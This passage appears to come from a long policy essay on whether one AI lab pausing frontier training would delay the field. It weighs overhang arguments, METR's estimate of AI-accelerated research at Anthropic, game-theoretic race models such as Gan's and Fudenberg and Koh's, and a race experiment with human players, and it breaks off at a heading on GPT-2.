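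Catch-up also worries people who care about safety. Astral Codex Ten explains that gradual progress gives researchers time to find faults in weaker models first, and that a pause might replace it with one giant jump when the pause ends. A commenter on *against argument from overhang risk*, an essay on LessWrong, estimated the size of that jump after a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give 64 times the compute for the same money. The commenter assumed that better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and that spending would double every year, for a factor of eight. Together, these would make the next training run effectively about 32,000 times as large.

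The essay objects that each of these factors depends on demand from AI labs. If the labs stopped large training runs, chip makers would invest less, fewer researchers would enter the field and investors would spend less, so progress would accumulate more slowly. Other commenters reply that chip makers have many other customers, and that a ban on only the largest runs would let most research continue.

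History offers little support for large overhangs. Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, searching for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while aircraft engines kept improving. A jet-powered car broke the record for the first time in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stalled again. Heninger suggests that catch-up is rare because governments seldom lift restrictions completely, investors and talented people leave restricted fields, and demand falls for the inputs those fields need.

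These reasons apply much less to a single lab. It can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and its rivals keep buying chips, attracting investors and training researchers in the meantime. The demand objection in the LessWrong essay is also much weaker when only one customer stops. A lab that paused alone could therefore catch up more than Heninger's cases suggest, especially if it kept running small experiments during the pause. But its rivals would have the new chips too, so the lab would be catching up with a field that was still advancing, not overtaking it.

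A lab that stops training also misses experience that it can't buy later. For example, AI Impacts says a training run with 10^28 arithmetic operations would go better if the lab had done one a tenth of that size a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, help with hiring and speed up research, so a lab without new ones would resume with fewer of these advantages. Partial catch-up seems more likely than either extreme, though there is no good estimate of c.

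Some companies have argued against slowing down at all, on the grounds that AI should advance while chips are scarce so that no large surplus, or overhang, builds up. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a good reason to doubt the company's motives, but it doesn't settle whether a paused lab would catch up.

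### When AI speeds up the research

This section has so far treated a month of progress as a fixed amount of capability, but that amount seems to have changed, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for such work.

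Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI was still mainly helping human researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

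If every leading lab has doubled its speed, a three-month lead now represents as much capability as a six-month lead did before. If the leader stops, the second lab still needs three months to catch up, so the frontier still stalls for three months. But each month of delay holds back twice as much new capability, and a lab that pauses for three months misses what used to be six months of progress.

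The result is very different if only the leader has sped up. If the second lab moves at half the leader's speed, it needs six months to cover a three-month lead. A target the leader would have reached in 12 months takes the second lab 30 months, a delay of 18 months. A lab with AI research tools that no rival could match would be very hard to replace, and premise 2 would not hold for it.

OpenAI's recent results make this unlikely for Anthropic. If the two labs had been level in October 2025 and only Anthropic had then doubled its speed, OpenAI would have been six months behind a year later. Instead, their best public models tied on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, though either lab could have had much stronger unreleased models. METR's estimate does fall to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. That could mean the others sped up less, but METR says Anthropic's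 earlier scores may instead have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The acceleration could also continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If each lab's speed depends only on how good its own models are, the second lab will reach each level of capability g months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. If the leader stopped, the delay would therefore still be g months, even though the capability gap between the two labs keeps widening while both continue.

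The same tools could make those months more useful for safety work. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI for the company's overall progress to double, because experiments still need compute and each new improvement is harder to find than the last. In informal polls, staff said they worked about 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If safety researchers got similar help, they could do work in a three-month delay that would once have taken several years. But METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, whereas it is often hard to tell whether a model is safe.

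## What economic models predict when one lab slows down

Premise 3 is that rivals don't slow down when one lab does, and the main evidence for it so far is what people at the labs say. Economists test such claims by modeling what a lab gains and risks by moving faster, then working out its best response to each choice its rivals might make. In most of the models below, each lab chooses its speed once and keeps to it. The most detailed model, from November 2026, contradicts the premise but mostly supports the conclusion. When one of three labs nearly stops in that model, the other two also slow down, but only enough to delay the frontier by about two months.

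### Patent races

The oldest of these models describe firms competing for a patent. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, considered n identical firms that each decide at the start how much to spend on research. Spending an amount x gives a firm a chance h(x) per unit of time of completing the invention, and the first to complete it takes the whole prize. If all the firms spend the same:

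expected wait for the invention = 1 / (n × h(x))

When more firms compete, each spends less, but the invention still arrives sooner. The same result describes what happens when a firm leaves. If one of three dropped out and the other two didn't react, the expected wait would rise by 50%. In fact the other two spend more, so it rises by less. (If h grows with the square root of spending and firms hardly discount the future, Loury's equations imply a rise of 41%.)

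Premise 3 holds easily in this model because rivals speed up. The delay is still large because the invention depends on luck and a third of the chances of making it are gone. The large delay applies poorly to AI, where progress has been fairly steady and the labs mostly pursue the same improvements.

Loury's model has no leader or follower, but *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) models a race in which firms can be ahead or behind. It found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. By that logic, a leader's pause would intensify the race as its rivals caught up. But *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the model with human players and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind, and that investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted.

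### Races in which haste is dangerous

A patent race harms only the losers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the possibility of disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. The model also has a parameter for enmity, meaning how much teams mind a rival's success. At maximum enmity, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

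The table gives the probability of disaster for µ = 2 and maximum enmity, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. More teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

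If a lab left a three-team race of this kind, the remaining two would take more care, and the risk would fall by 11 to 33 percentage points. In the model, some team always builds the AI, and because the model doesn't include time, it can't show whether the lab's exit would delay the AI.

Knowing how close rivals are can raise or lower the risk. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that competitors compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Harder competition raises the risk because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Harder competition seems more likely for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose public test scores were close in 2026.

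Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found instead that the risk can be highest with only two competitors. In this model, looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A player who is more careful than that loses strength without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless. Having more than two competitors can reduce the risk because a little extra strength is then less likely to decide who wins.

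In this model, one lab's caution improves safety only if that lab is the most reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, only the winner's safety matters. A lab's restraint looks much more useful if the danger adds up across labs, as the next model assumes.

### What a racing lab weighs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a numerical model of a race between three equal labs. Each lab starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and the race ends with an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The takeoff period is the time between these two points.

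In the model, each lab decides once what share of its compute to give to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Compute doubles every six months, but doubling the pace of capability research takes four times the compute. If a lab gives capability research 50%, its takeoff period lasts 18 months.

Gan measures the danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. This adds up over the takeoff period to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). More capable models raise the hazard, and so does training a stronger one. But safety knowledge builds up, and one year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the hazard at every later level of capability. A slower lab reaches each level with more safety knowledge, though it also spends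 longer at that level.

With all three labs at 50%, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which produced *How to pace the US frontier*. Each lab contributes a third of the hazard, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three.

If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize for commercial leadership worth half of the industry's value, and all three labs split the other half equally. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much arriving early matters. With κ = 0.075, a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who finish together has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three finish together.

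The last piece is V, the value of a month. It is the amount by which the cumulative hazard falls if all the labs slow down enough to finish one month later. Suppose that just one of N labs is thinking about doing so:

1. Only its own models become safer, so the total hazard falls by V/N.
2. It loses r, the monthly discount rate, because it receives everything a month later.
3. Its odds of winning the prize get worse, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff, where π is the prize's share of industry value.

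The lab accepts the extra month if the gain in step 1 is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying everything by N gives the condition for a racing lab:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule makes every lab finish a month later. The hazard falls by the full V and nobody's odds change, so the only cost is the discounting:

V ≥ r

With three labs, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first part of the racing lab's hurdle is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. If V is 3%, for example, all three labs would gain by waiting another month together, but none would wait alone.

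If all the labs followed the single rule that maximizes their combined payoff, they would cut research to 0.06% of compute. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. That payoff includes only the labs' own losses from a catastrophe. Counting everyone else's losses would strengthen the case for going slowly, though customers would also wait longer for better models.

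The model can show how a race at 50% would change if one lab behaved differently. It doesn't show that labs would choose to race at 50%, because Gan picked κ to produce that result.

### If one lab of three nearly stops

Gan fixes one lab's research share at a lower level and works out the best choice for the other two.

| Research share of the lab that slows down | Rivals' research share | Rivals' takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopt the lower share |
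|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

When the lab nearly stops, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That 18-point drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve by holding every lab to the slowing lab's research share.

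Gan doesn't report how long the rivals then take. The third column is a calculation from the paper's formula for arrival dates, which becomes the following with the baseline numbers, if x is the research share in percent and T the takeoff period in months:

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

For x = 35, the square root is 1.195 and the bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.185 and T is about 20.1 months. A cut of almost a third in research compute delays the rivals by only two months, partly because the square root reduces the cut's effect and partly because their compute keeps growing.

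So the frontier arrives two months late, compared with 51 months under the common rule. The simple delay formula in the previous section gives no delay when labs start level, so the two months come entirely from the rivals' decision to slow down.

Most of the fall in risk, which looks more impressive than the delay, depends on the assumption that the three labs are separate and equal sources of danger. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, because one of the three sources had almost disappeared. Only the last four percentage points come from the rivals' response. If the two racing labs instead accounted for all the danger between them and made the same choices, the risk would be about 71%. Which version is closer to the truth depends on the kind of catastrophe. The risks of accidents at separate labs add up, but if the main danger comes from the first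 AI to surpass all human experts, removing a lab that would have tied for first changes much less.

Under Gan's payoff formula, the slowdown also lowers the lab's own expected payoff, though only by about a fifth. The lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1%, but a lower risk of catastrophe partly makes up for this. Its rivals' payoffs more than double.

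If all three labs slowed to 0.06%, each would do more than three times as well as in the race. But a lab that then returned to 50% would do about 40% better still. For labs that care only about their own commercial stakes, the game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, not an assurance game.

### When rivals slow down and when they speed up

Rivals in the model slow down because their own position has changed, not because they are following a good example. When one of three labs drops back, each of the others' chance of winning the prize rises from a third to nearly a half. A head start now changes a rival's odds by more, which is a reason to speed up. But each rival also expects to be richer if nothing goes wrong, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down.

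Which effect wins depends on the size of the prize. Call the prize Π, and let B be the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and they speed up when the prize is smaller than that. With two labs, the right-hand side is zero, so any prize is large enough. With three labs the prize must be worth more than three times B, with four more than eight times, and with five more than fifteen times. The more labs there are, the likelier it is that a small act of restraint by one makes the rest go faster.

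Gan's baseline sets the prize, Π, at exactly three times B, the amount each lab keeps anyway. This is the threshold at which rivals don't respond to a very small cut by one lab. If one of three labs nearly stops, the same payoff formula puts the threshold at about Π = B, and rivals would speed up only if the prize were worth less than that. The baseline prize is well above this threshold, so rivals would slow down.

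When the winner takes nearly everything, rivals race harder from the start, but they also have more reason to slow down when a competitor drops out.

Nobody knows how large the prize is. If the AI market continues to support several profitable companies, B could be large compared with Π, and premise 3 would be more likely to hold. But if an early lead brings lasting dominance, rivals should slow down somewhat.

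### Fewer labs, or the same labs going slower

A lab could also close, leaving fewer competitors. With the baseline prize, Gan's hurdle for accepting another month of delay is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Research takes 11%, 50% and 95% of compute respectively, and with four labs safety research uses the other 5%. Two labs take about 28 months, with a 53% probability of catastrophe.

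The estimate that closing a lab would slow the frontier by ten months, compared with two months if the same lab nearly stopped, depends on the assumption that two labs are together as dangerous as three at the same research share. Under that assumption, each remaining lab is responsible for half of the danger instead of a third, so it has more reason to be careful. But a competitor's closure doesn't make the other labs' models more dangerous. If the danger per lab stays fixed, Gan's alternative formula gives two labs a hurdle of 7.5%, almost the same as when the third lab stays open but nearly stops.

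Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more firms raise the risk, but for a different reason. In Gan's model, every lab has its own compute, so an extra lab adds chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its part between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, they devote more of it in total to speed and less to safety.

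One worry is that rivals would hire a closed lab's staff and rent its chips. In the fixed-pool model, two firms that took over all of a third firm's resources would together progress more slowly than the three had, because they would put more of the total into safety. The result would change if investors funded a new competitor to replace the lost one, or if the closure also brought the remaining firms new money.

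The paper also identifies a critical number of firms. Below that number, a firm can expect to benefit from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Above it, firms race to build AGI even though each expects to be worse off if it succeeds. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that firms do this because a catastrophe caused by somebody else would hurt them anyway, so they may as well try to win. A company may therefore be sincere when it warns that the technology it is building could be disastrous.

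This model gives more grounds for optimism about one lab's restraint than Gan's does. UChicago Harris reports that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals who suspect that the lab will resume at full speed in six months have much less reason to change their plans.

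### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, and the results are sensitive to some of them. If arriving early mattered half as much, racing labs would choose 8% research instead of 50% and face a 49% risk. If it mattered twice as much, they would choose 95% and face an 81% risk. No one has measured how much arriving early matters for AI companies. Customers' readiness to switch to the newest model could make it matter more, because the first lab gains customers quickly, or less, because it soon loses them to the next.

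A 75% chance of catastrophe is also far above most estimates. When Gan refits the model to 25%, the racing lab's hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. One lab's slowdown would presumably achieve less too, since there is less risk to remove. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are lower still, at 5% to 10%. Below about 12%, the model can't reproduce a race at 50% research for any value of κ, because labs' impatience and disregard for harm to other labs would already push them to go faster than that.

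The model leaves out most of what the previous two sections described. Its labs all start at the same level. They learn nothing from each other, so one lab's slowdown can't deprive the others of ideas. They also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so the model may overstate the downside of a short slowdown. Safety spending is fixed, although labs might use part of a slowdown to spend more on safety.

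The largest simplification is that each lab sets its research share once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that firms also decide only once in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A lab in such a model can't slow down for three months to see who follows, or threaten to speed up again if nobody does.

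## Whether one lab's pause could lead others to pause

Premise 3 fails if one lab's pause changes what the other labs do. The labs watch one another closely, so a lab that sees a rival stop could stop too. The one-decision models in the previous section rule out this response. In economic models where firms react to each other, one firm's restraint can spread, provided that each firm expects racing to be dangerous and can see what the other is doing. The second condition is harder for AI labs to meet, because rivals can't see most of their progress.

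### The stag hunt

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after an example from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. He described hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though each could catch a hare alone. A hunter's best choice is therefore whatever he expects the others to choose.

For two AI labs, the stag is a joint slowdown. Suppose this is worth 4 to each lab, racing while the other slows down is worth 3, racing together is worth 2 and slowing down alone is worth 1. If both choose at the same moment, and p is the probability that the other lab slows down:

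value of slowing down = 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

value of racing = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Slowing down is better for a lab only if the other lab is more than 50% likely to slow down too. Two labs that would both prefer a joint slowdown can therefore end up racing if each expects the other to race.

When one lab pauses publicly, its rival no longer has to guess whether it will pause. With invented payoffs of 4 for joining the pause and 3 for racing, the rival does better by joining. In a prisoner's dilemma those two payoffs are reversed, and the pause only helps the rival. The lab that moves first has to judge which kind of rival it faces. If q is the probability that the rival would join, pausing first is worth 4q + 1(1 − q), compared with 2 for racing, so pausing is better when q is above one third. If the lab can resume quickly when the rival doesn't join, and so ends up with 1.75 instead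 of 1, q only has to be above one ninth. The example illustrates why a visible and reversible pause requires less trust than one in which neither lab can see the other's choice.

The labs may not be in a stag hunt. In Gan's model, labs that care only about their own commercial stakes face a prisoner's dilemma instead. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, but states have different interests from companies.

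If a lab pauses because it has found something alarming in its own model, its rivals learn that racing may be more dangerous than they thought, since they build their models in much the same way. A rival that preferred racing might then prefer a joint slowdown.

### A race in which firms can react

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, published a model of how competing firms react to each other in September 2026. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and each sees the other's progress immediately. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen, and the danger stays the same or grows as the firm gets further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms that pause above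 the threshold remain at risk until it catches up, because their existing models are still dangerous.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns:

profit = e^(αA − βB)

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together.

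The danger grows as racing firms leave the threshold behind, so Fudenberg and Koh condense it into a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly as much as it is worth under the changing rate. If R is the value of racing forever from the threshold, per unit of current profit, and r is the rate at which firms discount the future:

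effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β)

The table shows the plans the firms can sustain, meaning those that neither would gain by abandoning alone. Pacing means both firms advance at the speed of the threshold. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
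| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Below the lower cutoff, each firm expects to earn more if both race than if both pace. They race because they prefer to, rather than because they are trapped, so a pause by one would not persuade the other to pause unless it changed the other's view of the danger. The public may still want both to slow down. The model includes only the firms' own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

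The middle range is a stag hunt, though Fudenberg and Koh don't call it that. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race forever does best to race too. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because its time at the threshold carries no risk.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms that keep to the threshold then give up little growth, so even a small danger makes pacing worthwhile. The firms in the model can't influence g, but real labs do much of the safety research themselves.

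### The leader waits for the follower

The leading lab has the most advanced AI, so at first only its restraint reduces the danger. Under the pacing plan, the leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safer future. It waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both labs pace their development.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in the middle range, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly at the threshold, and the follower's is 0.10. Racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader, per unit of its current profit. If the leader waits but the follower races on after catching up, the leader gets 0.3396, a loss of 1.5%. If the follower paces after catching up, their formulas give the leader about 0.370, a gain of 7%. On these numbers, the leader should wait if it thinks the follower is at least 17% likely to pace. Waiting risks little here because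 the lead is small and the leader can start racing again as soon as the follower passes the threshold.

A rival that keeps racing after the leader pauses may still be willing to cooperate. A rival willing to match the leader's pace and one determined to race behave the same way until they catch up. If the lead is three months, the leader may have to wait three months to learn which kind of rival it faces.

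The plan also fails if safety is too far behind. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, two level firms wait only if safety can catch up before racing would have raised their profits by about 13%. Otherwise they race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed to disaster in the meantime. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If that is right, purely profit-seeking firms might not wait even if they trusted each other completely.

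### Progress that rivals can't see

In the model, mutual pacing holds largely because each firm sees the other's moves immediately. If both firms pace and each would answer any cheating by racing forever, a firm gains little by cheating, because its rival starts racing at once. But AI labs don't see each other's progress immediately. A lab can use an AI model internally for months before releasing it, and rivals learn little about it until then.

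Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between a firm's internal progress and the release of the resulting model. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap, and the cheater earns higher profits until a disaster strikes.

If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing is sustainable however long a rival's response takes to reach the market, and if it is below the lower cutoff, pacing is unsustainable at any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. If it is too long, the firms are in something very like a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer pacing but neither can trust the other to keep to it. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag at which pacing survives is 0.61 units of time, during which a cheater's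 profit rises 84% above the pacing level. With a constant hazard of 0.7, the longest lag is 0.20 and the gain is 22%.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the lag. That works only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, and they may not. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment, and details that would reassure a rival can also help it catch up.

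### People playing a race game

The model describes firms that calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave, using the choices of 338 people recruited online and playing in 172 pairs. Each player acted as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players didn't know when it would end.

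The player who got further won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules give players an incentive to choose Unsafe when their opponent chooses Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe expect about 27 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always chooses Safe wins the prize and expects about 103 points.

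Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for patterns in the 2,888 choices made after the first round, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, so a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time.

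Position mattered too, though the evidence is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step that player was behind. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first choices. There was no such pattern among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations were found after the fact and do not prove cause and effect.

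A game like this can show that people often respond to a rival's restraint or recklessness, even when the rules reward a sudden grab for the lead, but not how a company's board would respond to a competitor's pause. The players saw every move their opponents made, whereas labs see little of their rivals' work. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone, which would give companies more reason to care about what their rivals do. And a company can spend weeks deciding how to respond, while investors and customers press it to keep going.

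The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful strategies spread. With a maximum risk of 90%, the most successful strategy was to begin with Safe and then copy the opponent. At 60% it was to begin with Unsafe and then copy, and at 10% it was always to choose Unsafe. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint does best when the danger is high.

Amodei offers some testimony that real labs copy each other's good behaviour. He says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's position near the front also leads others to race. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic,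 which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. Adopting a rival's safety practice to win over job candidates is also a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

### Irving's conditional pause

In November 2026, Irving proposed a practical version of this idea, the conditional pause, in which a leading lab stops at least its frontier training and resumes if its rivals don't join. He was replying to Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), which he thinks criticizes only the weakest kind of unilateral pause.

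The lab defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. This makes it much easier to start than a coordinated pause, which would require several companies to agree on what counts as capability research. Irving expects the lab to work with other companies and countries later to strengthen the definition and make it compatible with theirs.

However, outsiders can't easily tell how much a lab has given up by pausing, as Anthropic's latest delay shows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished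 pretraining some models and would use the time and compute for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after so public a statement, but neither commenter could check whether the pause was real.

Irving would reassign capability researchers instead of dismissing them, so the lab could restart quickly and its threat to resume would be believable. But some of those researchers may not want the new work, and rivals would be glad to hire them. The risk of losing them grows with the length of the pause. An engineer who would happily spend six weeks on safety might look for another job after a year without a training run.

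Deciding when to resume is harder. Irving does not think a company would agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an unconditional one, even though a conditional pause seems less risky. The company would have to act, or promise to act, on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' strategy, which he says companies seldom do. Managers are used to acting on a failed test or a missed sales target. They would find it much harder to judge whether a competitor's silence means that it is considering a pause or using the time to get ahead.

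Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative follower slows down only after it catches up, so a lab that pauses will find it hard to tell before then whether a rival will join. If the lab is three months ahead and resumes after six weeks because nobody has joined, it gives up before such a follower would have slowed down. If it waits until the follower catches up, it gets better evidence but has lost its whole lead. The lab could reduce the ambiguity by stating in advance what it would accept as joining, such as a rival's public commitment to stop its next pretraining run once it has caught up, with an outside evaluator to confirm it.

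### How rivals might read a pause

Rivals may see a pause as a sales tactic, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's safety advocacy gets it accused of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. A pause is more convincing than an essay because it costs the lab money, but the limits that make a conditional pause affordable also make it less convincing. If the lab stops only one kind of training, keeps selling its products and can resume within weeks, a sceptical rival may conclude that it has given up very little.

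A pause by the leading lab would persuade rivals more than a pause by a lab in fourth place. The fourth-place lab gains if everyone stops, so its rivals have good reason to suspect its motives. The leader has more to lose, and its pause also affects the frontier directly. Any lab that pauses would be more persuasive if it published its reason, particularly if that reason was a fault rivals could look for in their own models. If two labs found the same fault, each would have grounds to stop that didn't depend on trusting the other.

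Rivals that believe the pause is real could still choose to keep working through it. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would take more risks, because a company needs a lead and some market power to afford costly safety measures. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent of the company.) In Fudenberg and Koh's model, losing the lead does no harm if both firms then pace. If the follower races past instead, Decker is right that the pause has given up a valuable lead. The experiment also suggests that a lab that falls behind by pausing may cut corners to recover.

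Having several rivals makes waiting more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh's model and the experiment each have only two players, but at least four other companies could produce the most advanced models if one leading lab stopped. If each of four rivals had an 80% chance of joining, independently of the others, all four would join only 41% of the time. Each rival is also less willing to join because it knows a single holdout would spoil the slowdown. However, the heads of several labs said in September 2026 that they wanted a slowdown, so their decisions are probably not independent, and a pause by one might prompt several to act together.

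Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This test is clearer than Irving's because the pausing side asks its rival directly whether it will slow down, instead of inferring the answer from its behaviour. A lab could do the same by inviting its competitors to negotiate on the day it pauses, and resuming if they refuse.

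## What happened when labs held models back or promised to pause

No leading lab has stopped all its frontier training and stayed stopped long enough for its rivals to pass it, so past cases can't test the whole argument. In most of them, the lab delayed a release but kept training. These delays can show how soon a rival had something similar, but not how much later the frontier would have advanced if the lab had stopped work. The cases are also few, and companies choose which delays to announce.

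### History: GPT-2 in 2019

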